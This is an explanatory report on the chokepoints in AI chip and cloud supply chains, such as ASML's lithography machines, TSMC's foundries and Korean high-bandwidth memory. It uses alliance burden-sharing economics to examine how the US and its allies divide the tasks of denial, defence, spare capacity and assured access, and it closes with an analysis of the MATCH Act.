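# Who should protect the chokepoints in chip and cloud supply chains: how allies divide the duty and the cost

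## The chokepoints in chips and cloud computing, and what protecting them involves

Artificial intelligence runs on a small class of very dense chips, and most people who use it reach those chips through rented computers in distant data centres. Making the chips and running the data centres takes hundreds of separate steps in many countries. Most of these steps have many competing suppliers, but at a few, one to four companies, often in a single country, do work that nobody else can match. Such a step is a chokepoint because everything downstream stops if someone destroys it or withholds its product.

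Most of the chokepoints are in the United States or in places friendly to it, chiefly the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their governments broadly agree that the chokepoints need protection, but disagree about what protection includes, who has a duty to provide it and who should pay. Much of the disagreement stems from where each step in the supply chain is located.

### The path of one chip

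Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, designs chips such as Rubin but owns no chip factory. Its engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and design software turns that description into a layout of many billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Three companies dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, which is based in Oregon and German-owned. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85%. A 2025 forecast in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) put it at only 75%, probably because the two research firms define the market differently. For the most advanced chips, the concentration is greater than either figure reflects. A single product has about 85% or more of the market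 for some design tasks, and factories require designs to be checked with particular tools before they accept them. The tasks also run in a fixed order, so a company that replaces one tool must redo every later step of a process that takes one to two years.

The finished layout goes to the factory as a set of masks, which work like photographic negatives. A lithography machine uses light to copy each mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, one layer at a time. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the immersion type adds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb light at that wavelength, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing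 a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. It also has about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and Nikon and Canon of Japan supply most of the rest. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines worldwide in 2025, along with 131 of the older immersion DUV machines. DUV machines print most of the layers on even the most advanced chips, and a factory without EUV can use them to print finer patterns by printing one layer several times, at higher cost and with more defects. Governments therefore argue over sales of DUV machines as well as EUV.

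ASML depends on chokepoints of its own. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is its only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops the light sources in San Diego, which gives the American government one of its legal grounds for regulating a Dutch machine. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

Between exposures, deposition machines lay down films that may be only a few atoms thick, and etching machines cut the printed pattern into them. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead this field. Teece and Linden's *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* ranks Tokyo Electron third among all makers of chip equipment and gives Japan 32% of the equipment market in 2019. Japan is stronger in materials. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, and have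 60% or more of the market in another seventy advanced materials. These figures are several years old, so they show the general pattern more reliably than today's exact shares.

The factory that makes Rubin belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Using a foundry saves the designer from having to build its own plant. A cutting-edge plant could already cost more than $12 billion in the early 2020s, according to CSIS's *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*. The foundry spreads that cost over many customers, and long production runs help its engineers raise the yield, the number of usable chips from each wafer. Both effects favour the biggest foundry. TSMC, in Taiwan, took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).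 *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) puts its share for the whole of 2024 at 64.4%.

Those percentages combine old and new kinds of chip. For the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of production at about 90%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market before TSMC did. But taking over TSMC's orders would require much more than making such a chip. In the second quarter, Samsung's foundry share slipped to 5.9%, while TSMC's main advanced lines had no spare capacity.

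A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so Rubin has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the computing part. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron, an American company, had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate the investment firm Bernstein made from export statistics, reported in Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026). Both companies are under South Korean jurisdiction, so this change would hardly affect which government has a hold on the supply. The overall market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, is more open. China's CXMT had 9% of it in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*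 (2026), up from 4% in the second quarter of 2025.

Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. For AI chips, this means mounting them side by side on a base with extremely dense wiring, and TSMC does much of that work itself. Firms based in Taiwan and China together hold over 70% of the broader market for contract packaging and testing, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. Chinese companies are already among the leaders in this step.

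Thousands of finished processors go into a single data centre, often one owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing on a global scale. Hyperscalers own networks of very large data centres and rent out processing, storage and software over the internet, so a hospital or a start-up can use an AI processor for an hour without buying one. Their size lowers their costs, because they buy in bulk and keep the same machines busy with many customers' work. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures that put Amazon's share of the cloud infrastructure market at 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. Their joint share fell only slightly over the year, from 63% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) to about 61%, while the market grew by more than half.

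Users reach data centres on other continents through undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. Four companies build most of the long-distance systems: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Technologies of China. The routes can be as much of a chokepoint as the builders, because many cables pass through the same straits and come ashore at the same few places.

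| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based | Share, measure and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) | Over 85% of the market together, 2026 estimate | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with optics from Carl Zeiss SMT | Netherlands, Germany | 100% of the market, 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
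| All lithography, including DUV | ASML | Netherlands | About 83% of the market, 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Japan: 32% of all chip equipment, 2019 | Teece and Linden |
| Photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others | Japan | Most of world supply, early 2020s | Teece and Linden |
| Foundries, all chips | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of revenue, Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
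| Most advanced logic chips | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of production, 2026 | Stimson Center |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 26%, 19% and 16% of revenue, Q3 2026 | TelecomTV |

### What makes a step a chokepoint

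A large market share suggests a chokepoint but doesn't prove one. It also matters whether the market is concentrated in one firm or in one country. No cloud company has much more than a quarter of the market, and a customer in a dispute with Amazon can move to Microsoft, with some trouble. But the three leading companies are all American, so a US government order could cut that customer off from all three at once. HBM production is likewise divided among firms but concentrated in one country, South Korea.

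How long a replacement would take matters at least as much. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 alone, and a newcomer would have to match decades of such work while ASML kept advancing. Even an established supplier can have trouble with a single new generation. SK hynix, then the market leader in HBM, had problems with the data signals in its newest product, HBM4, which delayed customer approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce analysis that Kwon cites. Chip designers who try unproven tools risk a failed attempt, which Kundojjala and colleagues estimate costs $50 million to $100 million at the leading edge and delays the product by six to twelve months.

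Chokepoints also differ in how much the customer still needs from the supplier after the sale. A lithography machine requires spare parts, adjustment and upgrades for as long as it runs. ASML (2026) reported that €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 came from servicing and upgrading machines already in place. This income rose by 26% in the year, which ASML attributed to a larger stock of installed machines, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to EUV machines in the field. A government that can stop the servicing therefore has some power over machines that left the country years ago. Users of design software are similarly dependent, because most now pay for a fixed term and lose access if they stop paying. Cloud customers depend on the supplier entirely, because they never hold the machine. An AI processor, by contrast, can run for years without help from its maker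 once it has been delivered, legally or otherwise.

Allies don't control some of the chokepoints. China supplies almost all the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, as the Stimson Center notes. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories also need, until the war in Iran halted its production in 2026. Allies can look for substitutes in such cases, but they have little to protect.

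### Four tasks under one word

When governments talk about protecting a chokepoint, they may mean denying rivals access to it, defending it physically, building spare capacity, or keeping supply open to friendly countries. These tasks need different tools, and the country that can do one of them is often not the country that gains most from it.

Denial means keeping critical technology from a rival, mainly through export controls, which are rules that forbid a sale or service abroad or require a government licence for it. The United States has pressed hardest for denial, to slow China's progress in AI. But the machine that matters most to this effort is Dutch, and Dutch law governs its export. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, described the difficulty in December 2024. She said that, having set the rules, she had to "make damn sure" that Chinese buyers could not simply get the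 same goods from Japanese, Korean or European sellers, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dutch bear part of the burden, since their toolmaker loses sales in China and the Chinese ambassador has told their government that its alignment with Washington would have consequences.

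The positions are reversed for physical defence. TSMC's most important factories are within range of Chinese missiles, and although Taiwan has its own armed forces, only the United States is strong enough to deter a Chinese attack with much confidence. Taiwan gains most from that deterrence because its survival as a self-governing democracy is at stake. Every country that buys Taiwan's chips also gains, including many that would send no forces to defend it. Taiwanese commentators speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for the island's chips gives the United States a reason to defend it.

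Spare capacity means factories, stocks or suppliers that could take over if the main source failed. The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. TSMC, the Taiwanese company best able to build the plants, plans six factories in Arizona, one of which was running in May 2026. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries, with another $250 billion in credit from their government. Taiwan supplies much of the money and skill, while the security goes mainly to American buyers. Decisions about spare capacity also affect Taiwan's physical defence. Many Taiwanese suspect that each factory abroad weakens the reason for defending them at home. The Stimson Center reports that the American approach has already reduced their trust in the United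 States, though it also argues that closer ties between the two industries could strengthen the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry.

The last task, assured access, is easy to overlook because it concerns friends rather than enemies. A holder that uses its chokepoint, even against a friend, gives its customers a reason to find a way around it. In 2019 Japan, displeased by a South Korean court ruling on forced labour during the Second World War, restricted exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other materials that chip and display makers need. Only Japan could guarantee the supply, and South Korea's memory makers and their customers around the world had the most to gain from a guarantee. Japan did not announce that it would lift the curbs until March 2023. By then, as Teece and Linden describe, several Japanese suppliers had invested in plants in South Korea to get round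 their own government's restrictions. South Korea had also set aside at least ₩2.5 trillion in grants and tax deductions to help its firms buy foreign suppliers, and had offered to pay 40% of the investment when foreign suppliers of certain technologies built plants in the country.

### Lead state and holder state

The lead state is the ally that provides most of the protection and sets most of the rules, in these cases the United States. A holder state is a country with a chokepoint firm or site on its territory. The holder states here are the Netherlands for lithography machines, Germany for their optics, Japan for photoresist, South Korea for memory and Taiwan for advanced chips.

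The United States and the holder states have different legal powers. Washington can list foreign companies that nobody may supply without a licence. Under its foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or components. In December 2024 it widened this rule so far that, on CSIS's reading, practically every chip in the world counts as American in origin. No ally has a real equivalent, but the holder states can generally add particular goods to their own control lists. In June 2023 the Dutch government did this to require licences for chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled. Japan did the same that year for 23 types of equipment, under a 1949 trade law. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain allies' failures to match American controls, and that willingness and the capacity to enforce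 also matter.

The United States is a holder state too. It is home to the makers of most chip design software and much of the etching and deposition equipment, and to the three largest cloud companies. Its allies need assured access to all of these. A firm and its sites can also fall under different governments. TSMC is Taiwanese, but its Arizona factory is subject to American law. For an Amazon data centre near Frankfurt, Germany is the holder state of the building and the United States is the holder state of the company. German police can guard the site, but an American sanctions order could oblige Amazon to cut off a customer inside Germany.

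## Why allies tend to under-provide shared protection

Protecting a chokepoint often benefits countries that contribute nothing to it. Economists call such protection a public good because the provider cannot easily exclude others and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Each government tends to weigh only its own benefit against its own cost, so an alliance can end up with less protection than its members would jointly be willing to pay for.

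### Why the largest ally pays most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why NATO members tend to under-provide shared defence. An ally keeps spending until one more unit of defence is worth to it only what the unit costs. But that unit also protects the other allies, so the efficient level is the one at which the value of one more unit to all the allies together equals its cost. Because each ally considers only its own benefit, the alliance stops short of that level.

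A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose four allies each have a net benefit of b ln Q − q, where Q is the alliance's total protection, q is the ally's own spending, and b measures how much the ally values protection. A unit of protection costs 1 and has a marginal benefit of b/Q to an ally, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Let b be 6 for the largest ally and 2, 1 and 1 for the others.

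The largest ally spends until another unit of protection is worth only what it costs (6/Q = 1), which gives a total of 6. The next unit would be worth a third of its cost to the second-largest ally and a sixth to each of the two smallest, so these three spend nothing. The largest ally therefore pays the whole bill but receives 60% of the benefit. The four allies together value the next unit at 10/6 of its cost, so the efficient level is higher, at 10, where 10/Q = 1.

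If the second ally agrees to spend 2, the largest will cut its own spending to 4, and total protection will stay at 6. A campaign for fairer burden-sharing can therefore succeed without making the alliance safer. How the allies divide the cost of reaching 10 also matters. If they split the entire bill in proportion to benefit, the largest ally would still pay 6 and the others would pay 2, 1 and 1. The three smaller allies would be worse off than when they got 6 units free. If the allies split only the cost of the four additional units in those proportions, all of them would gain. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend that allies share marginal costs in the same proportions as they share additional benefits.

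In practice the burden is less lopsided than in the example, partly because a country that receives free protection can afford to buy some more. Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures, and found that larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. Its army was fighting an independence movement in Angola as well as serving the alliance.

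Later economists called such private gains joint products, because one contribution produces them together with the shared benefit. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993), a survey of the field, treats the joint product model as the main alternative to the pure public good model. In the example above, the second ally's share of the protection covers only a third of the cost of another unit, so it would pay for one if private gains covered the other two-thirds. Refusing an export licence offers very few private gains, but a chip factory offers jobs, skills and perhaps first claim on the output in a shortage.

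With joint products, distrust among allies can also increase shared protection. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that an alliance whose members distrust each other may maintain larger forces, since each member arms partly for its own purposes. Similarly, a government that doubts that its allies will supply it in a crisis may build a factory that adds to the whole group's spare capacity.

Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the largest ally could get smaller allies to contribute more by threatening to stop contributing itself. The largest ally values its own contribution most, so it loses most by withdrawing it, and even a successful threat would bring only a small addition from a small partner. If the abandoned partner fell to the enemy, the enemy would also grow stronger. An American threat to leave Taiwan undefended has the same weakness, since American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories.

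### How contributions combine

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that one country's ships can replace another's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a dyke does. Only the largest contribution counts for a best-shot good, such as a cure that one laboratory discovers and everyone can use.

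In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free-riding to be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A member who skimps on a weakest-link good cannot rely on anyone else to make up the difference.

The four tasks of protection fall under different rules:

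- **Physical defence** is mainly a sum good. Allied ships, missiles and air defences add to one another, so Olson and Zeckhauser's theory fits this task best.
- **Spare capacity** is close to a best-shot good at the leading edge. If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, the world would depend on the most capable plants elsewhere, and any number of factories for older chips could not replace them. For older chips and stockpiles, quantities add up.
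- **Denial** is a weakest-link good among countries that sell the same item, because a rival needs only one willing seller.
- **Assured access** is a weakest-link good across the steps of the supply chain. A chipmaker needs Dutch machines, Japanese photoresist and American software all at once, so the least reliable of these suppliers determines how secure it is.

Denial requires allies to completely withhold just one step, because a rival's factory also needs every step. The Netherlands can do this alone with EUV machines, but for etching tools the United States and Japan must both refuse to sell. For access, a friendly buyer needs only one reliable seller of each item. A supplier can also cut off one country while serving another, so access is the easiest of the four to reserve for allies that contribute.

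### An embargo that fails although it is worth having

Weakest-link goods may suffer less from free-riding, but they can still fail if one country would lose by contributing. Suppose three countries sell interchangeable chipmaking tools to a rival, and a complete embargo would bring them security gains worth 6, 2 and 2 but cost them 3, 3 and 1 in sales. The joint gain of 10 exceeds the joint loss of 7, but the second country would lose 1 overall by taking part, so it refuses. The rival can then buy from that country, and the other two have no reason to give up their own sales.

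The second supplier refuses because it would lose more than it would gain by joining the embargo. This is not free-riding, since its refusal leaves no embargo to benefit from. Appeals to fairness do not change its losses or gains. The other suppliers can make joining the better choice with a side payment or a penalty for refusing, either of which must be worth more than 1. The table uses 1.5.

| Supplier | Security gain | Lost sales | Net result of embargo | Net result if the first supplier pays the second 1.5 | Net result if the second faces a penalty of 1.5 for refusing |
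|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The embargo holds with either the side payment or the penalty, and the joint gain is the same, but different countries bear the cost. With the side payment, the first supplier gives up half its net gain. The third could contribute, but its net gain of 1 is too small to cover the whole payment. With the penalty, the second supplier accepts a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 1.5. The threat does not hurt the first supplier as long as the second believes it, but if the second still refuses, carrying it out is likely to hurt both. American governments faced this choice between payment and penalty in CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, and face it again over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to make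 allies match American rules.

Backfilling raises the payment each partner will demand to join. Suppose a supplier that refuses can capture half the sales that the other two give up. The second supplier would now gain 2 by refusing, whereas joining would cost it 1, so it will demand more than 3. The third supplier was willing to join before, but it would now gain 3 by refusing and only 1 by joining, so it will demand more than 2. The two payments total more than 5, but the first supplier's net gain is only 3. It can afford to pay both partners only if a supplier that refuses can capture less than 30% of the sales the others give up.

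New firms can also replace the lost supply. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) formally models Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking materials for South Korea. In the model, an export ban gives the cut-off customer a reason to invest in previously uncompetitive suppliers. Once the customer and its new supplier have paid for the switch, the customer may not return to its old supplier when the ban ends. The ban hurts the country that imposed it unless almost every existing and potential supplier cooperates. Park lists three costs of preventing this: side payments to other governments, market losses and political tension. But the model requires potential competitors that are already good enough to be worth investing in, which is more plausible for photoresist than for EUV machines.

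### What threats do to the countries they target

Recent economic work models in more detail how one country can compel another to act. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, uses ASML as an example. The American government demands that ASML stop certain sales to China and threatens to apply the foreign direct product rule if it does not. ASML complies only if it would lose less by giving up those sales than by keeping them and being punished. This condition, called the participation constraint, limits what the American government can demand.

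A dominant state can extend that limit by coordinating threats across separate economic relationships, which Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe as the source of its power in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. In the embargo example, the first supplier could therefore impose a large enough penalty, such as tariffs on cars, even if the second supplier needed none of its chipmaking tools.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when countries anticipate such threats. First, each government sets policies for its own firms, such as subsidies for domestic alternatives. The dominant state then threatens to cut foreign firms off from something it controls and makes its demands, after which production takes place. Because the dominant state can take everything a firm gains by keeping access, other governments try to make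 losing access less harmful. In the simplest version of the model, they stop using the dominant state's product altogether. Each government ignores the damage its withdrawal does to the others, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had made threats or prepared for them.

The embargo example shows how this can defeat a penalty. Suppose the second supplier can spend 0.8 in advance to reduce its dependence, which lowers the harm from a penalty to 0.5. Once it has spent the money, it will refuse to join, because its total loss would be 1.3 if it refuses and 1.8 if it complies. The remaining question is whether it would have spent the money in the first place.

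Without preparation, the second supplier would probably join the embargo, because joining would cost it only 1. But if preparation costs 0.4 and cuts the harm from refusing to 0.3, refusing costs 0.7 in total and is the better choice. The embargo then fails, and the second supplier has spent money only to protect itself from a partner.

A country can often protect itself cheaply because a dominant state's power over it depends heavily on near-complete control of an input. In a simplified formula that Maggiori uses, the loss a country suffers when cut off from an input is proportional to −ln(1 − ω), where ω is the share of its spending on that input that the dominant state controls. If this share falls from 95% to 85%, the loss falls by more than a third. A further fall to 75% reduces the loss by less than half as much. A country therefore gains a good deal of safety from a modest alternative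 supplier, without replacing the dominant one.

Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can gain by binding itself to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network and its power lasts longer. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) shows that threats lead countries to move production home in advance. Offers of aid have a weaker effect of this kind, because a country that refuses them is no worse off than before. This is an argument for side payments, although the payer must find the money.

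A lead state must also decide whom to press. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that pressing many small firms works well because each ignores how its compliance weakens the others' position. Pressing the government works better when the lead state has little leverage over the firms whose behaviour it wants to change, since it can threaten other parts of that country's economy instead. ASML fits neither case neatly, because it has no similar Dutch firms that Washington could play it off against, and its need for American-made light sources gives Washington considerable direct power over it.

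Rivals can also make offers. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a country that imposes sanctions, its target, and a third country whose support both want. Neither side can credibly offer so much that it would be better off acting without the third country. They fitted the model to Russian oil, treating India and China as a single third country, and found that the sanctions could have been roughly 70% more effective if India and China had acted alone or had received a better offer from the sanctioning side. The division of the burden also depended on how much value was lost in payments between the sanctioning countries and the third country. To inflict the same harm on Russia, each side would set a tariff of about 40% if payments lost no value. If payments lost nearly all their value, the sanctioning countries would set a tariff of about 150% and the third country about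 20%. These figures do not carry over to chip controls, which concern sellers, while oil sanctions concern buyers. But an American offer to a holder state still has to compete with the orders China can offer and the retaliation it can threaten.

In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe using language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by increasing research and development at home. This supports the prediction that pressure produces both compliance and self-protection, but the self-protection was by the rival, China, so it does not show that allies have reacted in the same way.

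### Where the theory fits chips badly

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that every ally can supply the shared good at the same cost. This is a tolerable simplification for military forces, but it does not fit chip chokepoints, since only the Netherlands can withhold EUV machines. The location of firms, more than the size of economies, determines who can contribute to denial and who loses sales. A small state that holds a chokepoint may therefore bear a larger cost relative to its economy than the lead state does, the reverse of the pattern in the NATO example.

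The theory also assumes that all allies value the good to some degree, but governments may disagree about whether denial works at all. If the second supplier believes that an embargo will mainly speed up the rival's own toolmaking, its expected security gain may be zero instead of 2, and the payment it requires rises from just over 1 to just over 3 before any backfilling. Allies may also not share all of the lead state's gain. In *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant state restricts sales to its rival partly to make the rival's products less attractive to third countries, which then depend more on the dominant state. Countries that trade with both powers can lose bargaining strength as a result.

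Neither worked example accounts for time. An exporter loses sales at once, while the security gain is uncertain and may take years to appear. A side payment that is adequate today may be too small once a competitor enters the market, and a government that has to renew the payment every year may be unable to promise it credibly.

Finally, in the basic model of coercion, only one state can make threats, and its targets are small. Holder states have more power than that because the United States depends on their goods, and a penalty that damages their firms would also damage American chipmakers. Holder states could threaten to withhold these goods in return, though carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Bargaining between countries that depend on each other can end in several divisions of the cost, and the models do not predict which one the allies will reach.

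## The view that the United States should set the rules and enforce them on allies

Some American lawmakers and policy groups want to settle the bargaining over export controls by law. They think the United States should decide which chipmaking tools China may not buy, give its allies a fixed time to adopt the same rules, and then apply American law to the companies of any ally that has not. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would do this. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. By early December it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

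### The case for one rule

Supporters of the act worry more about chipmaking tools than about chips. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a ban on selling them limits what China has today, while a ban on tools limits what it can make for years, according to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. So far China makes few AI chips of its own. Huawei is reportedly making 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors in 2026. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that this is less than 1% of the output of American-designed chips, after adjusting for quality.

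The United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan followed nine to eleven months later, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile. The rules still differ. American officials refuse licences for China by default, Dutch officials judge each application separately, and Japan requires licences for all destinations but has no embargo on China. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that these differences make the controls only as strong as the "weakest link". China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate it cites, the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340, though only some of these make advanced chips.

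Supporters also say that the United States has already tried persuasion for years. American officials began working with the Dutch in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a three-way agreement in 2023. CNAS says these talks made real progress, but that allied companies still sell China older lithography machines that can make AI chips, and still service machines already there. It blames a coordination problem, in which no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. If that is right, a common deadline might be enough, because each ally would act once it knew the others would too. An ally that expects to lose even from a complete embargo, like the second supplier in the earlier example, would also need a payment or a penalty.

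The other main argument is fairness to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, the Republican who leads the Senate bill, complains in a release from his office, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), that the status quo "puts American companies last". Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, says in the same release that the United States has borne the costs while foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

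The clearest difference is in servicing. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, as *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk says this work brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That looks too high for China alone, since servicing and upgrades for customers worldwide made up about 25% of ASML's sales in 2025.

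The complaint about lost sales is also stronger against some allied companies than others. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so it can take over sales they give up, while ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which the big American toolmakers do not make. American companies have not lost the Chinese market, either. ASML earned 19% of its revenue there in the first nine months of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron both depend on China for a larger share. Applied Materials would therefore lose sales under the act too, though its foreign competitors could no longer take those sales.

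### How American law can apply to a Dutch machine

The supporters' plan depends on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that have never been in the United States. Suppose ASML builds a DUV machine in the Netherlands for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American officials must first find a link between the machine and the United States. The original House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), accepts any of three:

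- **Production.** The machine is the direct product of American software or technology, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or whose major components are.
- **Content.** The machine contains controlled American parts.
- **Chips.** The machine contains chips that someone presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.

The content test comes from a separate rule. Normally, American law applies to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The bill sets that threshold at zero, so a single controlled part is enough. A toolmaker would have to remove all its American content to avoid the law. Even that might not help, because modern machines are full of chips, and CSIS reads the December 2024 rules as counting practically every chip as American in origin.

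The controls apply only to particular destinations and customers, so ASML can still ship the same machine to TSMC in Taiwan despite the link. For a sale to SMIC, ASML would need a licence from the US Commerce Department, and the bill requires the department to refuse it.

If ASML sold the machine anyway, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk. The cutoff is probably the most serious threat, since ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego. The bill also allows officials to supply American components to ASML only if it keeps them out of machines for China. They would then be regulating the light source, which is already under American jurisdiction, instead of claiming authority over the finished machine.

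### What the MATCH Act requires

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill with five co-sponsors from each party. Ricketts's co-sponsors in the Senate were Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

The April House text gives officials 60 days after enactment to list the chokepoint tools and the Chinese factories that the act covers. A tool qualifies if it has an American link and no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) mass-produces a tool comparable to the global market leader's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines "comparable" more exactly. Advanced chipmakers outside those countries, weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision, must prefer the rival's tool or be indifferent between the two. A Chinese etching tool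 could serve SMIC well, yet foreign etching tools would stay on the list if Intel would not choose the Chinese one. The House text also lists some tools automatically, including every immersion DUV machine.

The act then imposes two bans. The first covers sales of listed tools to anywhere in China, because a restricted factory could otherwise buy them through a front company. The second covers sales to certain factories of any product with an American link. Those factories are every Chinese plant that makes advanced chips and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run are exempt from both bans.

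Allied governments have 150 days from enactment to adopt the same bans, or policies with the same practical effect. American officials can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards alignment. If they cannot then certify that every allied supplier country has aligned, they must extend American controls to exports from those that have not. The controls include a ban on servicing equipment in the covered factories, and the bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

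If an ally aligns its controls late, American officials may still lift the controls on its exports. They must reimpose them within 60 days if they find that the ally has materially weakened its own controls. The act expires after five years.

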